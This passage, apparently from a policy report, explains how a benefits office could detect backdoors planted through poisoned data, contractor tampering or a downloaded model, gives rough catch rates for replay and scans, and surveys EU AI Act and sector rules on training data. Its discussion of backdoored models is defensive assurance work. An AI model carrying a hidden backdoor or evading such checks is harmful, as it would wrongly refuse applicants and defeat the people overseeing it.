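Suppose that, in 1,000 purchases like this one, five models would have a backdoor from poisoned examples, five from tampering by the contractor and one from the downloaded model. A full replay exposes all five cases of tampering. Vetting catches half of the poisoned datasets, and the scans catch 80% of the remaining backdoors from poisoning, which leaves an average of 0.5. The scans miss the backdoor in the downloaded model. The overall risk falls from 11 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, and two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the downloaded model, which neither the office nor the contractor trained.

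The person who decides on release can use this to judge where more effort would help. More replay would not help here, but starting from a model with better records might. The office could also limit what a hidden flaw can do, for instance by having a caseworker approve every refusal and every large payment. An AMLAS-style assurance case would set out these conditions next to the evidence. The person deciding also needs the authority to reject the model. Before the model goes live, the office checks that the weights on its servers match the fingerprint of the ones it tested. If an engineer has compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, the fingerprints will differ and the office has to repeat the tests.

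Once the model is in use, caseworkers decide 20 randomly chosen applications a day without seeing its recommendation. A fault that affects one application in 20 would appear in this sample about once a day, but collecting another 3,000 cases would take 150 working days, so monitoring is slow to find rare faults. If someone later discovers that a source was poisoned, the commitments show which versions of the model were trained on it.

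Retraining brings a new problem because the model helped make the latest decisions in the office's files. If it wrongly refused some applicants and caseworkers accepted those refusals, the next version would learn them as correct answers. The data policy should require a label on every decision that the model influenced. The retrained model also needs its own commitment, replay and test cases.

### What EU law requires

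No law requires the office to do all of this. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it sets requirements for both the data and the finished system and classes systems used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits and, as the National Law Review notes, hiring, education and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. As of December 2026, nobody has to meet the Act's data and accuracy requirements for high-risk systems yet.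 If the office's system comes into use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the office has until August 2030 to comply.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people it will be used on. (In the Act, "validation data" means data for tuning a model.) Developers must make the data as complete and accurate as they can, and must attend to where the data came from, how people labelled them, what they leave out and what biases they may contain. The requirements depend on the system's purpose, so the same data could be acceptable for one use and not another.

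The European Commission's text of *Article 15* covers the finished system. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy. Developers must also limit feedback loops like the one in the benefits office and, where appropriate, guard against poisoning of training data and of the pretrained models they build on. While the Act was still a draft, the JRC (2023), the Commission's research centre, warned that some high-risk systems might be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement, even with safeguards outside the model.

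Neither article requires evidence that the declared data actually produced the weights. A customer who wants replay or a proof has to put it in the contract. The 2026 amendment gives the customer a chance to ask for this, because it requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine.

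### Who checks

For most Annex III uses, including public benefits, the developer assesses its own system. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* provides for outside assessment of some biometric systems by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures of their own sector.

The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out its own. It can examine the model's weights only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. This order suits an assessor looking for gaps in the data, but many backdoor scanners need the weights, so those scanners would be used last or not at all.

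Under Annex VII, a developer whose training data fail the requirements must retrain the system before applying again, with no exception for systems that perform well in tests. For these systems, EU law in effect treats trustworthy data as necessary for a trustworthy system.

Access to the developer's data may not be enough for good testing. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says the association's members may also need high-quality independent datasets. A manufacturer's test data could come from the same hospitals as its training data and share the same gaps.

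### The public summary of training data

The company behind the downloaded model has a separate duty. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. The summary must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

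The developer must describe its public and private datasets, its use of customers' data and any synthetic data. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, or a shorter list if it is a small company. The list can help a copyright holder check whether a developer copied a large website. It is much less useful to the benefits office, because 250 poisoned documents could be on a small site that isn't listed. Outsiders also can't use the summary to confirm that the model learned from those sources. If another company modifies the model enough to count as the provider of a new one, its summary needs to cover only the data it added.

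### Aviation, medicine, space and data security

Other official documents divide the work differently. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. ECSS, the body through which European space agencies and companies agree on their standards, published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. The table compares these with EASA's guidance for aviation and the *AI Data Security* guidance that CISA issued with other American and allied agencies in 2025.

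| Document | The data | The training | The finished system | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Controls on collection, labelling and quality | A planned and documented learning process | Verification of the trained model and of the version installed on the aircraft | EASA, before certification |
| FDA principles | Representative of the patients; test data independent of training data | Sound software engineering and security | Tests in realistic clinical conditions; monitoring in use | FDA, for devices that need its authorisation |
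| ECSS handbook | Advice on selecting, preparing and validating data | Advice on methods and common mistakes | Testing, plus a "safety cage" around the model | Left to each project |
| *AI Data Security* | Provenance records, fingerprints and digital signatures | Trusted computing systems | Watching for changes in the incoming data | None |

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint development standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to satisfy regulators, as DO-178C does for conventional aircraft software.

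For space projects, the ECSS handbook on machine learning offers guidance rather than binding requirements, because the existing ECSS software rules were written for programs that do not learn. The handbook excludes the most critical category of software. For the rest, it recommends a safety cage, in which other software runs in parallel with the model and monitors for dangerous states. This reduces how much anyone has to trust the data or the model, provided engineers can specify the dangerous states.

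As a rule of thumb for classifiers, the handbook also suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding any model below 0.8. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A model that scores 90% on both has an F1 of 0.9 and misses one case in ten. ECSS says the acceptable level depends heavily on the use. An F1 of 0.9 may be good enough for sorting satellite images, but it is far below the reliability that safety-critical software needs.

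The FDA and EASA can refuse to let a product into use, so a developer has a strong reason to follow even their non-binding guidance. The data security guidance has no such authority behind it, but it is the most specific of the four about fingerprints and signatures, and a customer could copy its wording on them into a contract.

### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

Developers object that these requirements cost too much. The European Union partly agreed when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, saying the burden had been heavier than expected. It also lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation.

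In the benefits example, the office would spend more on caseworkers' time than on cryptography. If two caseworkers spend 15 minutes each on all 1,000 vetted examples and 3,000 test cases, they need 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The proof needs between five hours and three days of computing, so cheaper proofs would save the office little. It could save more by matching the number of test cases to the harm an error would do, since a model that only sorts the post would need far fewer than one that recommends refusals.

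Trade secrets are a harder problem because secret data is difficult to vet. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data, and notified bodies can inspect data remotely under security safeguards. The template for the public summary also protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about some sources than others. But the contractor can prove that it used no more than 4,000 secret examples without showing that any of them is harmless, and somebody has to read them to find out. A reviewer bound by confidentiality is a reasonable compromise, although the office then has to trust the reviewer.

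Critics can also point to documentation requirements that have had little effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the public summaries that the AI Act requires and had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, even though many major developers had released updated models. The AI Office could not yet impose fines then, so the count shows how little a duty achieves without enforcement, not how the rule will work now. Blankvoort and colleagues also cite a study that found model cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

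Their remedy is 242 measures for grading a summary's clarity, completeness and usefulness. Grading would expose vague or evasive summaries, but a well-written one could still be false. Paperwork is more useful when an outsider can check it against something the developer cannot easily change. If each summary had to include a fingerprint of the full dataset, the developer could still keep the data private, and an inspector who later obtained the data could check that they matched the fingerprint. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can already inspect a company's premises, appoint independent auditors and order the company to keep its data and documents.
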